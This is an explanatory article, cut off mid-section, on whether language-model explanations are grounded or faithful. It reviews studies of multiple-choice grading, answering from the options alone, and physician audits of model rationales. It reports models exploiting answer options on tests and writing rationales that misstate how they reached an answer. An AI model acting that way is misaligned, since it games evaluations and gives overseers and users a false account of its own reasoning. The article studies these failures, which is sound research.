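# Are language models' explanations grounded, or do they only read like expert reasoning?

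## What it means for an explanation to be plausible, grounded or faithful

Large language models are programs that developers train to continue text, first on large collections of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When someone asks a current model a medical or legal question, it usually gives reasons along with its answer, in the vocabulary and order a specialist would use. A doctor may read those reasons to decide whether to accept a suggested diagnosis, and a developer may read them to find out why a system went wrong. The doctor and the developer need different things from the reasons, so "a good explanation" can mean something different for each.

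A model's *rationale* is the reasons it writes for its answer, before or after giving it. Researchers have also used the word more narrowly. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) separates free-form rationales, which are ordinary sentences, from extractive ones, which only pick out words of the input. The concern that explanations only read like expert reasoning applies to free-form rationales, since a few highlighted words don't read like an expert's argument. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, records the objection that the term "rationale" implies human-like intent. That objection seems fair, so the word is used here to mean only "text offered as reasons".

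A *chain of thought* is a rationale that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a coherent series of intermediate steps leading to the final answer. Much of its appeal was that it improved performance, since writing out the steps lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps.

A *post hoc rationale* is one that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. A chain of thought can be post hoc even if it comes before the printed answer, because the model's computation may settle on that answer before the model writes the reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines post hoc reasoning as steps constructed backwards to rationalize a predetermined answer.

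### Convincing a reader and reporting a cause

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is *faithful* if it reports what produced the model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg took the two definitions from earlier work (Herman, 2017; Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) and complained that researchers kept confusing them. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences.

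Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the system relied on.

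They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, and ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation behind an answer, so a critic can always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the computation. Nobody can directly observe the underlying process in a form that settles how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

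In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call chatbots' explanations of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", where actionable means that the explanation helps someone make a better-informed decision. They add that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical terms may convince a patient, while a doctor reading the same sentence spots the flawed reasoning or the invented finding. They also point out that an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful if it sets out the mistaken reasoning that led to that answer.

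Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also recommend that decision-makers treat explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. These positions are in tension. A doctor who treats a rationale as an argument can check it against the scan and the textbook, and what happened inside the model matters little to her. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do with the next patient. The doctor needs the explanation to be grounded, meaning that the scan and the textbook support it, which is a separate property from plausibility and faithfulness.

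### Two ways of being grounded

A rationale is *grounded* if the supplied evidence or verified facts support what it states. Different statements need different support. "The scan shows fluid at the base of the right lung" needs support from the scan, and "bacteria commonly cause pneumonia" needs support from established medicine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, makes the same distinction between accuracy with respect to a given context, such as a document or an image, and accuracy with respect to general world knowledge.

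Models can be good at sticking to a supplied document but poor at answering factual questions from memory, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues scored Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 at 36.2% on the test that required answers to stick to a supplied document. On factual questions answered from memory, o3 scored 57.1% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%. A difference in difficulty between the two tests would not easily explain this reversal. Newer models have since replaced both.

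Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a simple test of whether supplied evidence supports a model's statement. The statement is supported if a generic reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. For example, suppose a model states that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. An encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth as February 1943 and the release as November 1968 supports the statement, although the reader has to do a subtraction. The test deliberately does not check whether the source is right, so a false statement can pass if the source is false.

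A statement can also be correct without being supported by its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they came from. One model's summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, though the article never gave the year. The same summary named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Over 90% of the material that the summaries added from outside the articles was wrong. The models are old, so this figure should not be applied to current ones, but the distinction between being correct and being supported by the source does not depend on the rate.

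(A warning about words. Maynez and colleagues, like most people who study summaries, use "faithful" to mean true to the source document. Readers of that literature should translate it as "grounded".)

A grounded explanation is not necessarily faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, which says that faithfulness "should not be confused" with giving a correct argument for the answer. A model can give a correct argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

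### One correct answer, four rationales

In an invented exam question, a 58-year-old patient has had a fever and a productive cough for four days. The examinee is given a chest X-ray and must choose the most likely diagnosis: (A) pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries; (B) bacterial pneumonia; (C) heart failure; or (D) pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The X-ray shows consolidation, a white patch where fluid has replaced air, in the lower lobe of the right lung. The left lung is clear and the heart looks normal. The correct answer is B.

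Suppose four models all answer B, and suppose that, as nobody can in real life, we know what produced each choice.

| What the model writes | What produced the choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The film shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. With four days of fever and productive cough, bacterial pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis." | The white patch and the symptoms together. Given a clear film, this model would have answered A. | Grounded and faithful |
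| "There is a dense opacity at the base of the right lung. Taken with the fever and productive cough, this indicates bacterial pneumonia." | The words "fever" and "productive cough" alone. This model would have answered B whatever the film showed. | Grounded but unfaithful |
| "Consolidation is visible in the left lower lobe, behind the heart. Pulmonary embolism does not cause fever, so bacterial pneumonia is the best answer." | What it says: the model's image processing registered the normal heart shadow as consolidation, and a false rule about embolism eliminated A. | Ungrounded but faithful |
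| "The raised white cell count and the right upper lobe consolidation confirm bacterial infection, making pneumonia the most likely diagnosis." | The position of the option. This model tends towards B when the alternatives score closely. | Neither |

The answer key contains only a letter, so each model gets full marks. A reader who sees only the left-hand column would also have little reason to prefer one model over another, because every rationale names a finding, places it in the lung and draws a conclusion in the tone of a hospital report.

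A radiologist with the film and the case notes would see that the left lung and the right upper lobe are clear, and that the question never mentioned a blood test. A physician would add that a pulmonary embolism can cause fever. Checking against the film and notes would therefore catch misstatements about the case, and checking against medical knowledge would catch false medical claims. But no amount of such checking can distinguish the two grounded rationales, because both describe the film correctly. They differ in what would have happened with a different film, so someone has to change the film to tell them apart.

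That difference does not affect this patient, who gets the right diagnosis either way. It matters when the next patient has a fever, a cough and a collapsed lung, because the model that did not use the film will answer B again, probably with another fluent rationale. Although the left-lung rationale contains falsehoods, it would be useful to a developer because it shows which fault needs repair.

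Real model output includes both right answers with explanations judged unfaithful and wrong answers with explanations judged faithful. Shen and colleagues collected chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact, and two annotators labeled each one faithful or unfaithful. The annotators called 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a right answer unfaithful (nearly a quarter), and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer faithful (nearly half).

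Given Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline, I would not rely on the exact proportions, because the annotators judged faithfulness by reading. They looked for outward signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but not that those criteria track what happened inside the model. More than half of the "unfaithful" labels went to chains whose logic broke down, and such a chain might accurately report a flawed process. The counts are better evidence that models often give defective reasoning with right answers than that the reasoning misreports how the model reached them.

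### Why expert prose is evidence when a person writes it

Readers who trust a well-written rationale are applying a rule that works well with people. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that we routinely infer what others think from what they say, because people's sentences draw on what they know and how they reason. The fallacy is to infer from this that whatever is good at language is good at thought. Language and thought are separable even in humans, since some people left with almost no language by a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess.

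Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain what the rule assumes. Nobody can test a person on every possible use of a concept, so examiners ask a few questions and infer the rest. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and write haikus that way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

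In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant string valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that humans can hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* must be *f\** itself. A human who answers every keystone question correctly therefore understands the concept. The same inference holds for models if the set of interpretations they can hold, *F*ₗ, equals *F*ₕ. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human does, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

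Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. With the concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given constraints, and as often when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong roughly 27 times in 100, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

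Students also recite definitions they cannot apply, which weakens the claim that a correct definition is a keystone for people. But this does little to support inferring understanding from a correct definition in models, which have read far more definitions than any student. The models in the experiment are well behind today's, and current failure rates may be much lower, but the argument about *F*ₗ and *F*ₕ does not depend on the rates.

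A radiologist learns to write "consolidation in the right lower lobe" while looking at films, with a senior colleague correcting her when the patch is not there, so she learns to write reports and read films together. A language model can learn to write such sentences from text alone. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model to predict the next piece of text rewards generally plausible text and does not directly reward factual accuracy, although later training can push towards it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) goes further and calls models' self-explanations plausible by default. A model's expert-sounding prose is therefore not good evidence that it has the expert's skill. A given model may still have that skill, but anyone who wants to know has to test for it separately.

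### Which studies test which property

Researchers have several ways of doing that, and they do not all test the same thing.

- Expert audits, in which specialists read the reasons behind correct answers, test grounding in the evidence and in established knowledge.
- Claim-by-claim checks also test grounding, by measuring what share of a rationale's separate factual claims a source bears out.
- Evidence removal takes away or swaps an input such as the X-ray. It tests faithfulness, specifically whether the answer depended on the evidence that the rationale cites.
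- Cue tests add a hint that shifts the answer and look for any mention of it in the rationale. They test faithfulness by looking for omissions.
- Edits to a chain of thought, and readings of a model's internal activity, test whether the written steps had anything to do with the answer. This is where the formal measures of faithfulness come in.
- Training experiments vary the reasoning that models learn from, to find out whether a model can pick up the plausible form without the grounding.
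- Tests of graders, both people and model judges (language models that grade other models' output), ask whether plausibility alone is enough to earn a good mark.

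## How short answer options leave the explanation unspecified

The four models in the pneumonia example all got full marks because the answer key contained only the letter B. The same would happen in any *short-option format*, where the grader looks only at a brief choice such as a letter, a label or yes/no. Such formats are common in *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) say that 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 were multiple choice. They estimate that only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of real ChatGPT requests asked the model to evaluate or compare things.

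### One letter fits many reasons

To justify B fully, a physician would have to explain what points to pneumonia and what rules out an embolism, heart failure and a collapsed lung. The answer key contains none of this reasoning. One rationale might reject embolism on the ground that it never causes fever, and another might accept that embolism can cause fever but reject it because of the white patch. These rationales contradict each other, but both lead to B and get the same mark.

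In symbols, let *r* be the rationale, *c* the option the model chooses and *c\** the key. The grader computes

score(*r*, *c*) = 1 if *c* = *c\**, and 0 otherwise.

Since *r* does not appear on the right-hand side, the score is the same whatever the rationale contains. (A developer who trains a model only on reasoning that ends in the right answer applies the same rule.)

Asking more multiple-choice questions only partly helps to distinguish a good method from a bad one. A model that ignores X-rays will fail on a question about a patient with a collapsed lung, because its method leads it to the wrong option. But more questions don't help if both methods lead to the same options on all of them.

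*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that an open question requires a model to produce an answer. The grader then has to decide whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers, which often have many possible wordings. A multiple-choice question supplies one correct answer along with several *distractors*, or wrong options, so the model only has to separate the correct answer from the rest, by any method that works. For medical exams, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) names three such methods: reasoning through the case, recognizing the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data.

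### How many right answers could be unsound

Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much this could matter. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions soundly and hits the key at rate *g* on the rest, by guessing or by some other unsound route. Its total share of right answers is *s* + (1−*s*)*g*, so the share of its right answers that it reached unsoundly is

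(1−*s*)*g* / (*s* + (1−*s*)*g*).

| Share solved soundly (*s*) | *g* = 0.02 (open answer) | *g* = 0.25 (blind guess among four) | *g* = 0.5 (two options eliminated, or yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 6% | 11% |

The arithmetic assumes that the answer key is right, that sound reasoning always leads to the keyed answer, that all reasoning is either sound or unsound, and that *g* is the same for all the remaining questions. The 0.02 for open answers is a guess at how often a wrong method produces the right answer when no options are shown. The formula also covers only how the model reached its answers. A model may guess B and then write a flawless rationale for it, so the formula doesn't predict how many rationales an expert would fault.

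A test score alone doesn't determine *s*. A score of 80% on four-option questions could come from a model that solves 73% soundly and guesses blindly at the rest, which would make about 8% of its right answers unsound. It could also come from a model that solves 60% soundly, always narrows the rest down to two options, and guesses between them, which would make 25% of its right answers unsound. The unsound share at a given score therefore depends heavily on whether *g* is close to blind guessing or well above it.

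### What models can do with only the options

To test whether answer options contain clues to the correct answer, researchers give a model the options without the question. If the options contained no clues, the model would score at chance.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it reached 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that machine-written wrong options are easier to tell from correct answers. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions are about images, the trained model got 51% right without seeing the image or the question.

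These figures show that the cues exist but, as Chandak and colleagues point out, not that a model uses them when it is also given the question. Training also taught the model patterns specific to each benchmark. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, prompted 12 models, including GPT-5, with only the answer options from three benchmarks, without training them first. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. They sorted 180 of the chains of thought by strategy and found that some models had used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In one case, the hidden question was what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a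 refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

More often, though, the model used the chain to recall facts about the options, eliminate false ones or try to work out the question. On ARC, when the model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the chains that ended in a right answer and 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a flaw, since a model that reconstructs the question and answers it has used some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

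The best argument for the format is that a model that answers correctly from the options alone may have inferred the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument in an audit of 12 benchmarks. Three models answered from the options and guessed the question, and the audit counted a shortcut only when the majority answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. Given the options "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a model may pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. Only the first counts as a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this rule cut the apparent shortcuts from 83% of questions to 6%.

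The 6% is hard to take at face value because a model that appears to infer a question may be remembering it. The audit also found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat reconstructing a question from its options as a possible sign of memorization. In their tests, the strongest models could do this for about one medical question in four. Accuracy held up on the questions those models could not reconstruct, so memory probably doesn't explain most of their scores, but it could still explain many of the reconstructions.

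Whether an inference is legitimate also depends on what the test is for. A model that works out that a question is about recycling and then answers it shows knowledge of recycling, but one that works out that a question is about fever and cough and then answers "pneumonia" shows only some medical knowledge, not knowledge of this patient's lungs. If its rationale then describes the X-ray, the inference doesn't support that description. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they could not see the video.

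### The same questions without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal instead kept the questions and removed the options, testing 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 2,576 medical exam questions. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. If open-answer accuracy stood in for *s*, then *g* would be about 0.64, and 38% of the correct multiple-choice answers would depend on having seen the options.

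That 38% doesn't measure how many answers were unsound. A doctor who can't recall the name of a rare disease may recognize it in a list for good reasons. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". When Chandak and colleagues converted two general benchmarks to open answers, they had to discard more than half of the questions because they were too vague or had several correct answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the full set, so part of the drop probably comes from the questions themselves.

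Numerical problems avoid most of this, because a question about a pressure or a wind speed has one answer with or without options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 such problems from atmospheric science. In one condition, the model saw four options and returned a letter. In the other, it had to write a short program, and the grader checked the number the program produced. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without.

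Ran and colleagues then tried to explain the gap away:

- They relaxed the grading of the computed numbers from 5% to 20% tolerance, so that near misses would count as correct.
- They corrected the multiple-choice scores for blind guessing with the standard formula (*p* − ¼)/(1 − ¼), where *p* is the raw accuracy. This is the illustration above solved for *s*, with *g* = 0.25.
- They removed 19 of the 67 problem templates, whose keys looked defective.

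After the first two adjustments, the six models still scored 20 to 39 points higher with answer options than without them. After the third, the gap was 12 to 27 points. Having to write code may explain part of the gap for the weakest models, but the stronger ones did about equally well with and without code on a separate set of problems.

The responses also showed how models got credit for wrong calculations. When a model's program gave a badly wrong number, its multiple-choice response often contained the same number, followed by the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its result was not among the options and then picked one anyway. A grader who looks only at the letter would mark such a response correct, even though the text shows that the calculation failed.

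Picking the nearest option is only part of the story. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, and among the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without, they saw this behavior only about 23% of the time. (Reasoning models are models that developers have trained to write a chain of thought before answering.) Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when the options came before the reasoning. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

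*E* = (*A*ₘ𝒸 − 1/*k*) − *A*ₓ(*k*−1)/*k*,

where *A*ₘ𝒸 is accuracy with *k* options and *A*ₓ is accuracy in free text. If *A*ₓ stands in for *s*, this reduces to (1−*s*)(*g* − 1/*k*), so *E* is zero when a model guesses blindly at whatever it cannot solve. It rises as the model gets more help from the options than a blind guess would give.

Multiple choice remained a good proxy for open-answer performance when a model wrote its reasoning before seeing the options and then had to choose immediately. Reasoning models generally can't do this, because they reason again after the options appear. Harder distractors didn't reliably prevent models from exploiting the options either. MMLU-Pro's options were harder for most models to exploit than MMLU's, but reasoning models still exploited MMLU-Pro more easily than other models exploited MMLU.

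An average gap can also hide disagreements on individual questions, so Chandak and colleagues compared formats question by question. They had Qwen2.5-7B solve competition mathematics problems in free text and used a rule-based checker to mark the answers. They measured each grading method's agreement with the checker using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors came from giving the model credit for problems it could not solve in free text. Their alternative, *answer matching*, hides the options and has a second model compare the free-text answer with a reference. It scored 0.97 even when the second model was very small.

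### Scoring the choice and the reasoning separately

None of these comparisons includes grades for the reasoning itself. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) graded it in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, using 300 grade-school math problems and 300 short logic puzzles. They gave each problem to five models in short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false form. A program scored the final choice, and trained students read the reasoning and accepted it only if every step was correct.

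The two scores often differed. On the logic puzzles in true/false form, when "false" was the right answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time but reasoned correctly only 68% of the time. So at least 86 of its 291 right choices, or about 30%, came with faulty reasoning. In the illustration above, the share would be 19% for a model that guesses at random when it can't solve the puzzle. A preference for "false" would explain the excess, and GPT-4o chose correctly only 68% of the time when the answer was "true". Gemma 7B, a small Google model, showed the opposite preference on the math problems. It chose correctly in 98% of cases when "true" was right and in 10% when "false" was right. A fixed preference for one answer can therefore push *g* close to 1 on the half of a test where that answer is right and close to 0 on the other half.

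Good reasoning can also end in a wrong choice. On math problems where the correct option was "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80% of the time but chose correctly 17% of the time. Song and colleagues saw models reach a number that was not among the options and then pick the closest one.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the five are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Each student graded a different batch, so nobody measured how closely two students would agree. But the lower bound of 86 follows from subtraction, and only a great many grading errors could reduce it to zero.

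When a question is badly written, a model's choice of answer may also not reflect its reasoning. The *BenchMarker* audit checked questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. Average accuracy was 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. The audit also found that repairs can introduce new flaws. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro raised the share of questions with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an atomic number changes after a series of emissions. The answer marked correct is "zero", and one of the supposed distractors is "does not change". A model could explain the physics perfectly, choose "does not change" and get no credit.

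These shares are approximate because the audit relied on model judges, which agreed only moderately well with human labels. Readers can see without a judge that the two options in the atomic number question mean the same thing.

### What multiple choice is still good for

Multiple choice has lasted because grading a letter takes no judgment. Two laboratories that grade the same letters get the same score, and a model can't raise its score with persuasive wording. Chandak and colleagues want to replace the format but accept that it reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests. They didn't test whether a model could inflate its score from an answer matcher by giving vague or multiple answers, so they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard.

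Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models with answer matching cost no more than testing them with multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often because they solved the problem first, failed to find their answer in the list and started again.

Multiple choice may also be good enough for ranking models, even if it inflates their scores. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 answers in both formats. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% without, but the order of the models did not change. Chandak and colleagues found that the order did change on MMLU-Pro and on a graduate-level science benchmark. Rankings are less likely to change with the format when the models are far apart in ability, which may partly explain why the two results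 differ.

A developer who only needs to know which of two models gets more questions right could reasonably stay with multiple choice. But even a correct accuracy ranking doesn't show whether either model's explanations are grounded.

### Answer formats that ask for more

Researchers have proposed several replacements, many of them borrowed from school examinations.

| Format | What it newly exposes | What it leaves open |
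|---|---|---|
| Open answer, compared with a reference | Answers that the model could pick but not produce | Whether the reasons are true, and whether they led to the answer |
| Answer computed by a program that the model writes | The calculation behind the number | Why the model chose that method |
| Separate verdict on each option | Distractors that the model would also accept | The grounds for each verdict |
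| Reason for each option | False grounds for rejecting a distractor | Whether those grounds produced the verdict |
| Choice plus a graded explanation | Unsound reasons behind right answers, and sound ones behind wrong answers | Faithfulness, and how far to trust the grader |
| Penalties for wrong answers, or stated confidence | How sure the model is, and when it would rather abstain | The reasons |
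| Questions with the right answer removed | Willingness to answer when nothing fits | The reasons |

Asking for a separate verdict on each option would make the pneumonia question harder to guess. The model would have to accept B and independently reject A, C and D, and random yes/no verdicts would get all four right only one time in 16. In the mathematics experiment, this format produced almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% against 52%), but its question-by-question agreement with the checker was only 0.43, because it often marked different questions correct. A bare "no" to embolism also doesn't show whether the model rejected it because of the film or because of a false rule about fever. The model would have to give a reason for each option to reveal the false rule.

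Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess gains nothing on average. A model that has correctly eliminated two options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing, so the penalty deters blind guessing more than guessing from partial knowledge. Shuffling the options is an easy way to find models that favor a position. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that this sensitivity to order diverges from accuracy, so a model can score well and still favor a position.

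*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answers to many questions and has the model match each question with an answer from the pool. The tester can then delete some of the correct answers and count how often the model still assigns an answer to those questions. Since the tester knows which answers are missing, no judge has to decide whether the model should have abstained. Raman and colleagues tried something similar by replacing an option with "No other option is correct". Most models lost between 2 and 15 points, which suggests that they had been relying on the right answer being present.

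Programs tie an answer to the work behind it more closely than other answer formats do. When the grader runs the model's code, the code produces the number, so for this step the displayed work is faithful by construction. Ran and colleagues adopted the method partly because models in earlier tests had described calculations they had apparently never carried out. Code also shows which method the model chose, and Ran and colleagues found that even strong models fell back on a textbook method when the conditions in the problem ruled it out. However, the grader still checks only the number, and a program can produce a number within tolerance for the wrong reasons. Most expert judgments, such as reading an X-ray, also can't be reduced to a short program.

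Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose that models justify the option they choose, and that graders score both the choice and the justification. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel", but writes in its justification that all three are forms of energy. A grader who sees only the chosen letter gives no credit, while one who also reads the justification can give partial credit. Reading the justification would also show when a model has justified a correct choice badly.

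Balepur and colleagues want graders to assess factuality, plausibility and faithfulness, but acknowledge that the field still lacks reliable ways to do so. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to faithfulness, because nobody can establish it by reading. Factuality is easier to assess, but it requires readers who know the subject. Song and colleagues could use students because the problems were at grade-school level. Specialists have to assess medical explanations, as they did in a study of answers to Spain's medical residency exam.

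## What experts find when they read the reasons behind correct answers

Researchers have judged the reasons behind correct answers by asking specialists to mark each rationale and by comparing rationales with commentary that specialists had already written. The second method is cheaper because a model can make the comparison, but the result then depends on how well that model judges.

### The GPT-4V audit

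In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians evaluate the rationales that GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, gave for its answers to 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each question in this quiz shows a clinical picture and offers five possible answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4V to write three sections, which let physicians identify which part had gone wrong: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning from both to an answer.

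Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, answered the questions without reference material and then with it. They then marked each section of GPT-4V's response correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's answer and explanation to refer to, and gave a reason for any mark below correct.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and the physicians answered 77.8% correctly without reference material, a difference that was not statistically significant. With reference material, the physicians reached 95.2%. But they found a flaw in at least one section of the rationale for 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, or about 60 of 169. They faulted the image description in 27.2% of the correct answers, the medical knowledge in 8.9% and the reasoning in 12.4%, with some rationales flawed in more than one section.

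Some flaws would matter more to a doctor than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye condition that shares a sign with the correct diagnosis but has a very different cause. A doctor might forgive the first mistake but not the second, because ruling out similar conditions is a large part of making a diagnosis.

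Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of these cases. If GPT-4V had guessed blindly whenever it could not solve a question, only about 10 of its 169 right answers would be guesses. For most of the right answers with flawed rationales, it more likely used something better than chance, such as the wording of the question, the part of the image it had read correctly, or memory of a published quiz.

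The rates are less certain than they look because only one physician marked each question. To check agreement, Jin and colleagues had additional physicians re-mark the 34 general internal medicine questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for the reasoning, 0.562 for the medical knowledge and 0.470 for the image descriptions. The physicians agreed least about the image descriptions, where they reported the most flaws, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different flaw rate there.

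The true rate of flaws may be higher than 35.5%. Among the nine physicians, those who answered more questions correctly also reported more flaws in the rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Perhaps the weaker physicians missed some flaws. But each physician marked a different specialty, so GPT-4V may instead have written worse rationales in the specialties where the physicians did well.

The audit doesn't show that GPT-4V's reasons were worse than the physicians', because nobody graded the physicians' reasons, although Jin and colleagues planned to do this later. Doctors also sometimes pick the right answer after misreading part of a picture. GPT-4V is several generations old, and its error rates should not be applied to current models.

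### Wrong reasons on the Spanish residency exam

Physicians in Spain who want a specialty training post sit a national multiple-choice exam, the MIR. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on it, which a hospital can download and run on its own hardware. Two were versions of Qwen3. The others were Google's Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, which is the same model with extra medical training. Across 1,552 questions, the three larger models scored well enough to rank among roughly the top 600 to 3,000 candidates, where nearly every specialty is still available.

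Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared models' reasons with commentary that physicians had published on past exam questions, some of it discussing the wrong options one by one. They found 108 questions with such commentary where the physician's answer also matched the official key. They asked each model to say whether each option was the one to mark and to give a one-sentence clinical reason. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then compared each reason with the physician's and labeled it "same", "valid" if it was different but clinically correct and sufficient, or "wrong". Reasons that were irrelevant, unsupported or too vague also counted as "wrong".

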